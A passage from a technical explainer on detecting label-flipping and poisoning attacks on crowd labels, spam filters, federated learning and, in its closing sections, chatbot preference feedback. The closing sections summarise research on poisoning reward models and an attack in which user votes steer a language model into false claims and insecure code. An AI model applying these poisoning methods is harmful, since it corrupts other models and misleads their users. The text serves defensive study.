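The method needs several labels per message. The operator can get them for bulk mail by grouping near-identical copies, but a personal letter usually has one recipient. In that case, the operator can count the reference classifier's prediction as another vote. The classifier in the earlier example passes 95% of good mail and 10% of spam, so a "good" prediction adds ln(0.95/0.10), or 2.25, to the "wanted" side. In the newsletter vote, this would raise the "wanted" total to 6.64, enough to outweigh the six accounts'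 5.08, provided the classifier's mistakes are independent of the users'.

Each labeller also has to label enough items for their errors to be estimated. *Adversarial Learning from Crowds* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes a collection of songs that 44 paid workers sorted into ten genres, with an average accuracy of 73%. The workers averaged 67 labels each, fewer than the 90 independent entries in a ten-class confusion matrix. In all three of the paper's collections, a few workers supplied most of the labels. A simpler model with a single accuracy for each worker is easier to estimate, but it can't represent someone who confuses only two particular genres.

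Most of the evidence must also come from labellers who do better than chance, because the observed labels would be equally probable if every correct answer were reversed and every labeller's error rates changed to match. If attackers supply most of the labels, the method can therefore infer the reversed answers and rate honest users as unreliable.

Finally, the method assumes that each message has one correct label, which rules out honest differences in taste. It also assumes that labellers err independently. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) states this second assumption formally: once the true label is known, one person's answer gives no information about another's.

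### Careless, biased and inverted labels

A confusion matrix can separate kinds of bad labeller that look the same on a single accuracy figure. The table shows how much one label from each kind changes the odds that a message is spam, and the last column gives the score α + β − 1.

| Labeller | α | β | After a "spam" label | After a "good" label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.90 | 0.90 | × 9 | ÷ 9 | 0.80 |
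| Guesses at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | no change | no change | 0 |
| Always answers "spam" | 1.00 | 0 | no change | – | 0 |
| Too quick to say "spam" | 0.95 | 0.60 | × 2.4 | ÷ 12 | 0.55 |
| Inverts most labels | 0.10 | 0.10 | ÷ 9 | × 9 | −0.80 |

A score of zero means that a crowd worker's labels don't depend on the messages. Researchers call such a worker a spammer, whatever the task. People who guess at random and people who click the same button every time both score zero, even though someone who always answered "good" would be 80% accurate if 80% of the mail was good.

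The biased labeller is still useful. Their spam reports are weak evidence, but their "good" labels are stronger evidence than the careful labeller's "good" labels. Removing everyone with a high error rate would discard these useful labels.

An account that consistently inverts labels is as informative as a careful one, because the method can flip its labels back. If the account belongs to an attacker, however, it is safer to discard its labels than to flip them. Once the account has a record of inverting, the attacker can start submitting correct labels, and the method will count them as evidence for the wrong class.

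The table doesn't cover coordinated groups, because each account in a group may have the same error rates as a careful labeller. The operator can detect such a group only by comparing accounts with each other.

### Test questions

A test question is an item whose answer the operator already knows, mixed in with ordinary work. It measures a labeller's accuracy without relying on other labellers, so a group can't pass just by agreeing with each other.

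A test with only a few questions misjudges too many workers. With ten questions and a pass mark of eight, a worker who guesses between two answers passes 5% of the time, and one with an accuracy of 0.9 fails 7% of the time. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 15, those figures fall to about 2% and 1%, but workers spend more of their paid time on items that the operator has already labelled.

Operators can reduce this cost by choosing which workers receive test questions. *RCTD* (Jin, Gong and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that groups workers who behave similarly, gives test questions to the group, and rejects the whole group if many members answer wrongly. Another method calculates a suspicion score for each worker and uses it to decide who receives test questions.

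Test questions are harder to use with volunteer mail users, who choose what to report. Test questions also miss an attacker who lies about only one sender, unless a question involves that sender's mail.

### One person with many accounts

In a Sybil attack, one person controls many accounts that appear to belong to independent people. Suppose one person runs the six accounts that called the newsletter spam and gives the same answer through all of them. The six labels then represent only one opinion, so their combined weight should be 0.85 instead of 5.08. The two careful labellers now easily outweigh them, and the newsletter has a 97% chance of being wanted. The Dawid and Skene method can make this overcounting worse, because it may give higher accuracy estimates to accounts that keep agreeing with each other.

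Shared mistakes can reveal that two accounts are connected. If two independent accounts are each wrong 10% of the time, they should share mistakes on about 1% of the messages they both label, or 2 in 200. Fifteen shared mistakes in 200 would be very suspicious, because chance would be unlikely to produce even one such pair among 10,000 accounts, which form about 50 million pairs. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* uses this type of evidence to identify adversaries who may be cooperating, by examining how the answers of pairs of labellers vary together.

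Accounts can make the same mistakes without being controlled by the same person or group. Many honest people will mislabel a genuine bank notice that resembles a scam, so the operator should give more weight to shared mistakes on easy messages.

Account records provide evidence that doesn't depend on the content of the messages. Suppose the 1,000 false reports in batch B came from 50 accounts, and 40 of those accounts were opened in the same week and reported from a few network addresses. Any one of these facts could have an innocent explanation, such as a university that registers its new students together and connects them through one address, so the operator should look for several that suggest coordination.

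A long history of good work is also evidence that a worker is reliable, but a short history is weaker evidence. Jin and colleagues therefore use the lower end of a confidence interval for each worker's approval rate, the share of past tasks that employers accepted. With a 95% interval, 9 approvals out of 10 count as 60%, while 180 out of 200 count as 85%. The method then ranks workers by this adjusted rate and by estimated reliability, and penalises large differences between the two rankings. It compares rankings because employers inflate approval rates, partly from fear of retaliation. In tests on four datasets with simulated Sybil attacks, Jin and colleagues found the method more accurate than earlier ones.

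Attackers can acquire good histories too. Bursztein reported that limits on how much each account can do had helped create an active black market in accounts and network addresses. He still recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute. With a limit of five, the attacker in batch B would need at least 200 accounts instead of 50.

### Attacks on the combined labels

The Dawid and Skene method copes well with attackers who always lie, because their labels soon lose influence. A cleverer attacker keeps its influence by telling the truth most of the time. Suppose an account labels 100 messages and lies about 10 of them. If the method correctly estimates the account's accuracy at 0.9, each lie has a weight of 2.20, enough to outvote two honest users who each have an accuracy of 0.7.

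Miao and colleagues automated this strategy. Their attacker knew the method and every honest worker's labels, and searched for answers that would change as many final labels as possible while keeping the malicious accounts' estimated reliability high. The accounts ended up agreeing with the crowd where they couldn't change the result, and gave false answers where the vote was close.

Researchers added simulated malicious workers to three real collections of crowd labels. In one, 64 workers had judged whether the smiles in 2,134 photographs showed enjoyment. When 27% of all workers were malicious, the attack changed nearly half of the final labels. Answering randomly or always lying had little effect. Two malicious workers with 250 labels each, fewer than the average honest worker had supplied, changed more than 10% of the final labels.

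The attack's effect depended heavily on the number of labels per item. The photographs had about 8 labels each. On 1,000 tweets with 20 labels each, the attack changed no more than about 2% of the final labels.

These figures count every changed label, including any that changed from wrong to right. *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) instead measures accuracy against the correct answers. It compares eight ways of combining labels on the same tweets, a set of product comparisons with three labels per item, and synthetic data.

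The Dawid and Skene method was among the most resistant to malicious workers who always gave the wrong answer. Its accuracy collapsed only as their share approached half, as the risk of reversed answers would suggest. But when the attackers lied about a chosen tenth or fifth of the items and told the truth about the rest, the method was among the worst at protecting the chosen items. Overall accuracy rose because the attackers supplied so many correct labels, so an operator who tracked only that figure would conclude that the new workers were an improvement.

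Two other methods protected the chosen items better. One was a neural network with no explicit reliability estimate for each worker, and the other was a vote that penalises workers who give uncommon answers on disputed items. No method did well against attackers who knew both the method and everyone else's answers. Collecting more labels per item generally helped, but giving each worker more items made no significant difference.

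Attackers can also exploit some systems that average numerical ratings and give more weight to workers whose ratings are close to the average. An attacker who pulls the average towards their own ratings gains weight, which lets them pull it further. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, did this with 700 documents that workers had scored for sentiment from −100 to 100. With 10% of workers malicious, the average estimation error rose to 93.69. Their experiments used squared distances, so if this figure is squared too, the typical error was about 10 points.

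Fang and colleagues proposed two defences. The first splits the workers on each item into groups, averages each group, and takes the median of the averages. Suppose eight honest workers rate a document 60 and two attackers rate it −100. The overall average is 28. With five groups of two, the attackers can distort at most two groups, so the median is still 60. Three attackers in three different groups would defeat it. The second defence estimates how much influence each worker has on the result and removes suspicious workers before averaging. They report that both defences substantially reduced the error.

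### Crowd workers who use language models

Labellers can make the same mistakes without coordinating. Suppose six crowd workers paste each item into the same language model and submit its answer. If the model is right 90% of the time, all six appear to be 90% accurate. Their combined weight is 13.2, although their six labels provide only as much evidence as one. When the model is wrong, they outvote two equally accurate workers who read the item themselves.

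Test questions may not catch workers who submit a model's answers, because the model can answer most of the questions correctly. A more promising method is for the operator to run several popular models on items with known answers and look for workers who repeatedly make the same unusual mistakes as one of them. Such matches are evidence that the workers share a source, but they don't show that the workers mean harm.

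Operators can create the same problem themselves when they combine labels from several automated sources. *CrowdAgent* (2025), a system for managing multiple label sources, combines conflicting answers with a Bayesian update like the one in the Dawid and Skene method. If two sources ran on the same language model, the update would count much of the same evidence twice. Lighter methods have a similar weakness. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) adjusts the weight given to evaluators of language models' answers according to how far their scores deviate, but evaluators who share an error may not deviate much.

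### False reporting outside the laboratory

The Gmail attacks of 2017 and 2018 are direct evidence that organised groups submit false labels to change a filter. Bursztein was in a good position to know about them because he led Google's anti-abuse research, according to *How to Successfully Harness Machine Learning to Combat Fraud and Abuse*, the listing for one of his talks. He doesn't say how many accounts were involved or whether any attempt changed the filter's decisions.

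He also describes a 2017 campaign in which a group of users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, left thousands of one-star ratings for the CNN app in Google's and Apple's app stores. If many of them were separate people using their own accounts, a search for accounts under shared control would have missed them, but the sudden rise in one-star ratings would still have been visible.

Bursztein warns against assuming that whoever benefits from false reports is responsible for them. Attackers have bought fake likes for other people's content to hide their own activity or to get the owners punished. By the same logic, a wave of "not spam" reports for one company's mail doesn't prove that the company arranged it.

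Shared malware labels carry a similar risk, although the evidence in *Trust Under Siege* comes from an experiment, not a real attack. Developers often label an app as malware when enough antivirus engines flag it on VirusTotal, a service that combines more than 70 of them. In the experiment, harmless Android apps still behaved normally after a tiny, known malicious file was hidden inside them, but an average of 20 engines flagged them.

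If those had been 20 independent labellers, each with an accuracy of 0.7, the odds that an app was malicious would have been about 23 million to one. But all the engines were reacting to the same planted file. Poisoning 1% of the training data with such apps reduced detectors' performance by 15% at settings meant to give few false alarms. To make a detector reject one chosen app, the attacker needed to poison only 0.015% of the data, or 6 apps in every 40,000. The attacker changed the apps as well as their labels, so this isn't strictly label flipping, but it shows that the number of sources that agree is weak evidence when they share a weakness.

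### When the server can't see the labels

In federated learning, each participant, or client, trains the model on its own device and keeps its data there. The server never sees the labels, so it has to look for signs of label flipping in the model updates that clients send.

Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, found that errors in the model's last layer can help reveal clients that flip labels. For each class, the training error is the predicted probability minus 1 if the label names that class, or minus 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the model gives a spam message a 90% probability of being spam. The error for the spam class is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 for an honest client and 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 for a client that has relabelled the message as good. These errors push the model in opposite directions, and the attacker's error stays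 large as the model improves.

Their defence picks out the parts of each update that relate to the two classes most likely to be involved, groups the clients by those parts, and excludes the suspicious group. It reduced attack success more than several earlier defences did in tests on three datasets with up to half the clients malicious.

Honest clients can still look like attackers. Some earlier defences treat unusually similar updates as a sign of coordination, which penalises honest clients that hold similar data. Others reject updates that differ from the rest, which can exclude a client whose mail is nearly all of one class. Jebreel and colleagues found that different kinds of uneven data need different defences. The server's operator should therefore check how a defence treats honest clients with unusual class mixes before using it to exclude anyone.

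## Can an attack be told from a legitimate change?

Batches B and D contain the same messages with the same submitted labels, but the 1,000 newsletter reports are false in batch B and honest in batch D. If the operator has only the messages and labels, a better detector won't help. The argument is short:

1. The test has two inputs: the batch's pairs (x, submitted label) and the checked history.
2. An attack and an honest concept change can produce exactly the same pairs after the same history.
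3. A test that receives the same inputs gives the same result.
4. So no test on these inputs can separate every attack from every honest change.

Adding randomness to the test doesn't avoid the problem, because a test that flags batch B 90% of the time will also flag batch D 90% of the time. If one in ten batches like these comes from an attack, the chance of an attack is 10% before the test and after it, whatever the result.

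Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made a similar argument about backdoors in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. In one example, they pasted hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels alone. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in other pictures. A dataset could contain cats in hats without any attack, so a detector needs some assumption about the data before it can treat the hats as suspicious. Many defences assume that poisoned examples stand apart in a model's internal representation, but an attacker who knows this can design examples that don't. Batches B and D are a starker case because the honest and poisoned data are identical, whereas the paper's examples use a trigger that looks like a natural feature.

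Researchers who study data streams have run into the same difficulty with "drift", their term for any change in the data over time. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) points out that nobody can know in advance whether a change in a stream comes from real drift or from an attack. Newer detectors give more detail about the change but not its cause. According to *What Changed?* (2026), detectors that monitor a classifier's errors treat every alarm as a change in p(y|x), while detectors that monitor only the inputs miss every pure concept change. It proposes a monitor with a separate statistic for each kind of change. Such a monitor would still give batches B and D the same diagnosis, a change in p(y|x), because it would have to use the submitted labels as y.

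### How far the premises hold

The second premise is only that some attacks match some honest changes. A change in taste is unlikely to have produced the 1,000 scattered flips in batch C, because people usually change their minds about a particular kind of message, such as a newsletter or a topic. The attacker in batch B succeeded by imitating that pattern. An attack on a single sender is therefore easier to disguise as an honest change than random damage to the whole filter.

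Pure label shift is also easier to recognise than concept change. Estimating the class mix without using the labels can distinguish batch A from batch B, if the estimate's assumptions hold. This check doesn't work for concept change, because the correct labels can change while the messages stay exactly the same.

Attackers also have limited resources. Korycki and Krawczyk expect real drift to become more common as a stream goes on, and attacks to be intermittent and make up a small part of the data. This is a reasonable assumption, but they did not measure it in real attacks. A small share of a batch can still include every copy of one newsletter, and legitimate changes start small too. Persistence may be a better clue than size. Readers who dislike a newsletter can easily keep reporting it, whereas an attacker has to keep finding accounts that the operator hasn't blocked. But if the operator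 waits a month to see whether the reports continue, readers who honestly object will receive another month of unwanted mail.

The first premise is the weakest for most mail services, because they have records besides the messages and labels. It holds fully for an operator who buys labels from a supplier and is not told who gave them or when.

### Evidence from outside the labels

The accounts behind the reports are often the quickest thing to check. In batch B, 50 accounts submitted all 1,000 false reports. In batch D, hundreds of subscribers would each have reported one or two copies. Suppose the operator's past cases show that half of all attacks, but only 2% of honest changes, came from so few accounts. With a prior chance of 10%, the chance of an attack becomes

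(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.02) ≈ 74%

The pairs alone could not change the figure from 10%. But the result is only as accurate as the two assumed rates, and few operators will have confirmed enough attacks to estimate them well. An attacker who buys 1,000 accounts with ordinary histories would also remove most of this evidence.

The speed of the change also helps distinguish an attack from a legitimate change. Readers tend to lose interest in a newsletter over weeks, whereas a script can submit 1,000 reports in an hour. However, honest reports can also arrive in a burst, for example after a news story about the publisher, and a patient attacker can spread reports out. The operator needs the time of each report to see how quickly they arrived, because a weekly total is the same whether they came all at once or steadily through the week.

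Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, show that the change an analyst sees depends heavily on where they divide the data. In their example, the average of a measurement climbs in small steps from 0 to 10 over 100 units of time. An analyst who splits the period in half finds averages of about 2 and 7, which looks like a single jump of half the true size. They consider drift detection ill-posed, mainly because people can rarely verify a real drift event in practice. Better accuracy after an alarm doesn't verify that drift occurred, since frequent retraining on recent data can improve a classifier whether or not anything changed. A mail operator therefore can't confirm that batch B was honest by retraining on it and checking whether the new filter agrees better with the next week's reports. If the attack continues, those reports will contain the same false labels.

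A third explanation is that the operator caused the change. If a new version of the mail app puts "report spam" where "archive" used to be, some readers will report newsletters by accident. These labels are honest mistakes rather than signs of an attack or a change in taste. The operator can easily check for this with a log of changes to the buttons, instructions and rules. If only half the users have the new version, the operator can also compare the two groups. If users report 6% of newsletters as spam in the new version and 1% in the old one, the button is a likely cause, particularly if reports have risen for every publisher and not just one.

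Later behaviour can also settle the question. If readers' tastes have really changed, subscribers who never pressed the button should be opening the newsletter less and cancelling it more. In batch B, they should be reading it as usual. The operator has to collect this evidence before deploying the new filter, because the filter will send the newsletter to the spam folder, where hardly anyone would open it anyway. In other applications the operator learns the truth independently of the labellers, as when a bank finds out months later which payments its customers disputed.

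### Checking a random sample

An operator can also have trusted reviewers relabel a random sample of the batch. The reviewers should not see the submitted label, the account or the reason for the check, because they may be quicker to reject a label they know is under suspicion.

If a share f of the labels is false, the chance that a sample of n labels contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

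If 1% of labels are flipped, a random sample must contain at least 299 labels (ln(0.05)/ln(0.99), rounded up) to have a 95% chance of including at least one flipped label. The required sample size rises quickly as flips become rarer.

| Share of labels flipped | Checks for a 95% chance of including a flip |
|---|---|
| 10% (batches B and C) | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.4% (40 copies of one newsletter) | 748 |
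| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The formula treats the checks as independent, which slightly overstates the number needed when the sample is a noticeable part of the batch. If 299 randomly checked labels are all correct, the operator can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the labels are false. A batch of 10,000 could still contain nearly 100 flipped labels, more than enough to suppress one newsletter.

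The calculation also assumes that reviewers make no mistakes and that every wrong label is an attack. Reviewers who err on 3% of messages would disagree with about nine correct labels in a sample of 299. If honest users mislabel 7% of messages, the sample would contain about 21 wrong labels without any attacker. One wrong label is therefore very weak evidence of an attack. The operator should look for a pattern, such as errors that all involve one sender or come from a few related accounts, and compare the error rate with that of earlier batches.

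To estimate a rate, the operator needs a different sum. The sample size that puts a 95% margin of error of 5 percentage points around a share p is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.05²

The required number of checks is largest when p is 0.5, where it is 385, so the operator can use that figure without knowing the rate beforehand. If the rate is near 10%, about 139 checks give the same 5-point margin. That margin is too wide to be useful when the rate is 1%, and narrowing it to 1 point requires 25 times as many checks for any given p.

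Random checks are inefficient for investigating one newsletter, because most of the sample will be other mail. Checking 30 of the 1,000 reported newsletters would reveal more about batch B than checking 299 messages drawn at random from the whole batch. But the operator can't use those 30 to estimate how many labels in the batch are wrong, because they come from the part that already looked suspicious.

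### Which rule should the reviewers apply?

The rule reviewers follow can decide the result. Suppose they use the older definition from the TREC laboratory tests, under which mail that somebody signed up for is not spam. They will correctly mark the newsletters in batch B as good, but they will also mark those in batch D as good, where the operator now counts unwanted mail as spam. All 1,000 honest reports in batch D would then appear to be false. More reviewers or a larger sample would only make the operator more confident in the wrong conclusion, and blind review wouldn't help, because the reviewers are applying their instructions accurately.

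Under the newer rule, nobody can tell from a newsletter's text whether a subscriber still wants it, so the operator has to ask the recipients. A random sample of 100 subscribers gives a margin of error of about 10 points, which is enough to distinguish a newsletter that 90% still want from one that 15% want. An attacker may have subscribed some of the accounts, so the operator should draw the sample from people with a record of ordinary use. Subscribers who ignore the question may also differ from those who answer.

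If the answers split evenly, neither label suits everyone. The operator could treat the newsletter as gray mail and filter it according to each reader's preferences, but that also requires deciding what the filter is for.

The filter's operator has to decide whether "spam" means unsolicited or unwanted, because the data can't show which definition is right. A content-moderation team might similarly have to decide whether a new advertising policy applies yet. The decision needs a date so that reviewers can judge older labels by the rule in force when users gave them. The operator also has to relabel the affected part of the trusted set and retrain the reference classifier, because until then the distance tests will keep flagging honest labels that follow the new rule.

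### Experiments that combine drift and poisoning

Few experiments include both attacks and legitimate change. Korycki and Krawczyk used 12 data streams, half of them artificial, with between one million and 9.6 million examples each, and inserted two kinds of attack. In one, they changed between 5% and 25% of the labels at random. In the other, they added between 10 and 100 small false concepts, each a coherent group of 250 artificial examples. They paired the same classifier with each of five standard drift detectors, which signal when it should adapt.

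At flip rates of 5% and 10%, accuracy fell but remained acceptable. At higher rates, the five detectors failed to choose good times to update the classifier, which often did little better than guessing. False concepts reduced accuracy more. With enough of them, the classifier did worse than guessing whichever detector it used, although 100 false concepts would make up only about 2.5% of a stream of a million examples.

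Korycki and Krawczyk also built a detector, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct recent examples and tracks how its reconstruction errors change. One safeguard, which limits the influence of extreme examples on training, helped most against scattered flips. Another, which models noise in the inputs, helped most against false concepts. With this detector, accuracy didn't fall sharply on any stream, even when a quarter of the labels were false.

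The result is consistent with the argument from identical batches. The detector works when poisoned examples differ from real changes in a way it can learn. Random flips and separately generated concepts probably differ in this way, but an attacker who copied a plausible change of taste would give the detector the same data as the change itself. The experiments measured the classifier's accuracy, not how often the detector correctly told an attack from real drift.

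*Online AutoML* (Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang, 2026) tested label flipping on network traffic from internet-connected devices. It monitored five continuously learning classifiers with the Early Drift Detection Method, which checks whether the gaps between errors are shrinking. The table gives the number of alarms for the undefended classifiers.

| Classifier | No labels flipped | 40% flipped | All flipped |
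|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | 13 | 13 | 10 |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 13 | 13 | 10 |
| Adaptive random forest | 13 | 3 | 10 |
| Leveraging bagging | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| Streaming random patches | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Three of the five classifiers produced at least as many alarms on clean data as on poisoned data. An operator who took each alarm as a sign of attack would have done worst on the clean data. Nwokoye and colleagues conclude that detected drift is not proof of poisoning. They also report that no alarm coincided with a flipped example, but this is hard to interpret because it was true even when they had flipped every training label. The study used one dataset and didn't repeat the runs, so differences of a few alarms may be due to chance.

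Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024) had more success separating poisoned examples from legitimate new ones in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*. Their model classified network traffic as harmless or malicious and already contained a backdoor. They replaced more and more of an example's features with values from other traffic and measured how much the model's raw score for "malicious" changed. If the replacements damage the trigger, the score should change sharply.

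One test used Gmail traffic, which was left out of training, to represent drift. At a moderate level of noise, the score changed by about 225% for poisoned examples, 150% for Gmail and between 25% and 75% for familiar clean traffic. When a family of malware was left out instead, poisoned examples still stood out, but the new malware looked like familiar traffic. An older poison detector had an error rate of 32% on familiar traffic and 72% on Gmail, so a method that works on a stable stream can fail when the stream changes.

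This approach works because the attacker altered the inputs. The labels in the experiment were correct, and the noise test was designed to detect a trigger hidden in the traffic. A false spam report does not change the newsletter, so the message contains no trigger for noise to disrupt. Attacks on the inputs can also interact unexpectedly with drift detectors. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, found that adding more correctly labelled poison sometimes made an attack less successful.

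### Honest groups that look like attackers

A minority of users can label content differently from everyone else for years without anything having changed. For example, on a service where users flag abusive comments, a phrase may be friendly in one dialect but insulting elsewhere. Speakers of the dialect mark comments containing it as acceptable, so a reference classifier that learned mostly from other users' labels repeatedly disagrees with them on the same kind of comment. These users may also live in the same region and have joined through the same community. All of this could also be true of the accounts in a coordinated attack.

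Suppose the service has 100,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to attackers and 5,000 to speakers of the dialect. A test flags 90% of the attackers, 20% of the dialect speakers and 1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 90 attackers, 1,000 dialect speakers and 949 other honest users. Only about 4% of the flagged accounts belong to attackers, and about half belong to dialect speakers, who make up 5% of users. If the operator discards the labels from all flagged accounts, the next model will have fewer examples of the dialect to learn from and will probably disagree with its speakers more often.

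New users face a similar problem because they have no track record and attackers often use new accounts. When a service opens in another country, thousands of new users join within days and may judge content by different standards. Filters for careless crowd workers and models of labeller reliability can also misclassify honest disagreement as poor work.

Tests that don't consider intent are more likely to mistake a legitimate change for an attack. *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow* (2026) describes a federated learning check that looks for anomalies in the updates clients send. It is meant to catch both malicious clients and honest ones with labelling errors or changing data. This helps in deciding which clients to investigate, but a hospital with an unusual scanner could trigger the same alarm as an attacker.

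An operator can take the cost of false alarms into account when deciding how strong the evidence must be. If training on an attack would do harm A and rejecting honest labels would do harm H, rejection is the better choice only when

chance of an attack > H / (A + H)

If an attack would be five times as harmful, the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%. The prior chance that the newsletter reports are an attack is 10%, which is below the threshold, but the account records raise that chance to 74%, well above it. H isn't the same for everyone, though. Losing 1,000 labels out of 100,000 may hardly affect average accuracy, yet those could be most of the labels that show the model how one group speaks. The operator should therefore estimate H for the people whose labels are at risk, not for the average user.

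A general sample of relabelled examples won't reveal the problem either. A random check of 385 labels would include about 19 from a group that supplies 5% of them, so the margin of error for that group would be about 22 points. An estimate within 5 points requires checking up to 385 of the group's own labels. Operators often don't know who speaks a dialect and may have good reasons not to guess, but they can sample by language setting, region or community. The reviewers must also understand the dialect, or they will reject its speakers' honest labels, just as reviewers using the old rule would reject the reports in batch D.

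## Ratings and preferences as labels for language models

Chatbot developers, like mail operators, collect labels from their users. Users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer, or choose the better of two answers, and the developer may train the next version of the language model on those clicks. A mail operator can write down a rule for what counts as spam, but two chatbot users can reasonably disagree about which answer is better.

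### From a click to a reward

When a user votes on a model's answer, the developer gets the prompt, the answer and a label of +1 or −1. If the user instead chooses between two answers, the developer gets a preference pair, made up of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one. An attacker can flip the label by voting up an answer that deserves a thumbs-down, or by swapping the chosen and rejected answers.

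During training, a language model writes many answers that nobody has rated. Developers therefore often train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's choices and give any answer a score. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, describe the most common form, the Bradley-Terry model. If R(A) and R(B) are the scores of two answers, then

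P(a person prefers A to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

The model's prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that 73% of people will prefer A. Training adjusts the scores to make the submitted choices as probable as possible, and a label has more influence when the model gave it a low probability. If a user chooses B here, the loss is 1.31 instead of 0.31, and the gradient on the scores is nearly three times as large as it would be for a vote for A.

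The developer then has the language model write answers, scores them with the reward model, and trains the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Two newer methods don't use a separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on preference pairs, and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains on single votes.

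### An expected mix that depends on the model

An operator can count thumbs-up labels as easily as spam labels, but the expected share of thumbs-up labels changes with every release, and it should rise if the new model gives better answers. Estimating the new share without the labels is also harder than it is for mail. Black Box Shift Estimation assumes that the distribution of examples within each class stays the same, but a new model writes different answers, so both the liked and the disliked answers change.

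In simulations in *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025), a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters won 98% of comparisons with a much smaller Qwen model, 74% with a Llama model and 50% with a second answer of its own. If the operator shows two answers from one model in random order, half the choices should go to the first answer whether users read carefully, click at random or invert every choice, so counting the labels can't distinguish these cases.

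Cai and Li make use of this by deliberately showing users answers from two unequal models. Let μ be the share of comparisons in which attentive people prefer the stronger model, and η a user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. The user should then choose the stronger model with probability

1/2 + η (μ − 1/2)

If a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model 74% of the time (μ = 0.74), a half-attentive user chooses it 62% of the time and a user who clicks at random 50%. The method uses expectation maximisation to estimate how attentiveness varies among users, then infers each user's level. It works without a second rating of any answer or the text of the answers.

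In most of the experiments, 400 simulated users made 50 choices each, and Cai and Li kept the 80% who seemed most attentive. The table shows how often a model trained on the choices beat the original model. In the last column, the filter used the users' true attentiveness.

| Expected share for the stronger model | No filter | Estimated attentiveness | True attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
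| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

The filter recovered more than half of the possible gain when the models were unequal, but none when they were equal. The simulation included careless users but no malicious ones. An account that inverted every choice would pick the stronger model only 26% of the time, so the method would probably rate it as completely inattentive and remove it. But an attacker who lied about only one topic would keep a high rating.

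The filter can also remove honest people. Cai and Li point out that a fully attentive user for whom the stronger model wins 60% of comparisons produces the same choices as a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 for whom it always wins. Someone who asks questions that both models answer well may therefore look careless. The simplest version of the method assumes that μ is known and the same for everyone. Cai and Li suggest estimating it from a few tens of comparisons labelled by experts, but 50 comparisons would give a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

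### Missing second opinions

Tests of labellers usually rely on questions with known answers or on several people judging the same item. Cai and Li note that a chatbot's operator can't choose what users ask, so it can't slip in test questions, and it can't require users to rate an answer twice. The Dawid and Skene method compares different people's labels for the same item, so it has little data to use when only one person reads each answer. *Every Thumbs-Up Can Become a Training Label*, a commentary by Ivezic (2026), contrasts chatbot feedback with federated learning, where the server can compare many participants.

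The operator can still use account records, such as an account's age and the number of votes it casts on one topic. It can also pay several raters to judge a sample of the same answers. But the raters may know less about a specialist question than the user who asked it, and they can't tell whether the answer solved that user's problem.

### When a reward model disagrees

The loss test carries over most directly. A reward model trained on earlier, checked choices can score a new pair, and the submitted choice is suspect if the model gives it a low probability. But ordinary preference data contains many such pairs. In *RLTHF* (2025), a reward model disagreed with 25% of the human choices in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of chatbot comparisons, and with 20% in TL;DR, a collection of summaries.

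The experimenters reversed all those labels and trained language models on both versions of the data with DPO. Reversal raised the win rate against the starting model from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF, but only from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR. The reward model therefore seems to have corrected more errors than it introduced, at least on HH-RLHF. A higher win rate doesn't prove that each reversed choice was wrong, because it also depends on the judge's preferences. An operator who treated every disagreement as a possible attack would have to check a fifth to a quarter of the data.

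A reward model's accuracy is a poor way to detect swapped labels in the same kind of data. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF. With 30% swapped, the smaller of two reward models still predicted more than 61% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The average gap between its scores for chosen and rejected answers was more sensitive, halving when about 16% of the labels were swapped. The larger model's gap halved only at about 33%. Even this measure would probably miss a targeted attack, which needs far fewer swapped labels.

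### Steering a model through its users' votes

Chatbot users write the prompts as well as the labels, which gives an attacker some control over the answers. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, simulated an attacker with an ordinary account who could send prompts and vote, but couldn't edit answers or reach the training data. The attacker prompted the model so that it sometimes gave a false answer, then upvoted the false answers and downvoted the true ones. This is label flipping only in the NIST report's looser sense.

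The main experiments used KTO to train Zephyr-7B, an open model, on 2,000 examples, 200 of them from the attacker. The attacker tried to make the model present an invented animal as real, repeat false financial news, or write code that skips a security check on web connections. The table shows how often the trained model gave the attacker's answer.

| Attacker's aim | Before, two choices | After, two choices | After, open question |
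|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 5% | 51% or 65%, depending on the prompts | Little effect |
| False financial news | 34% | 81% | Little effect |
| Insecure code | – | 53% | 60% |

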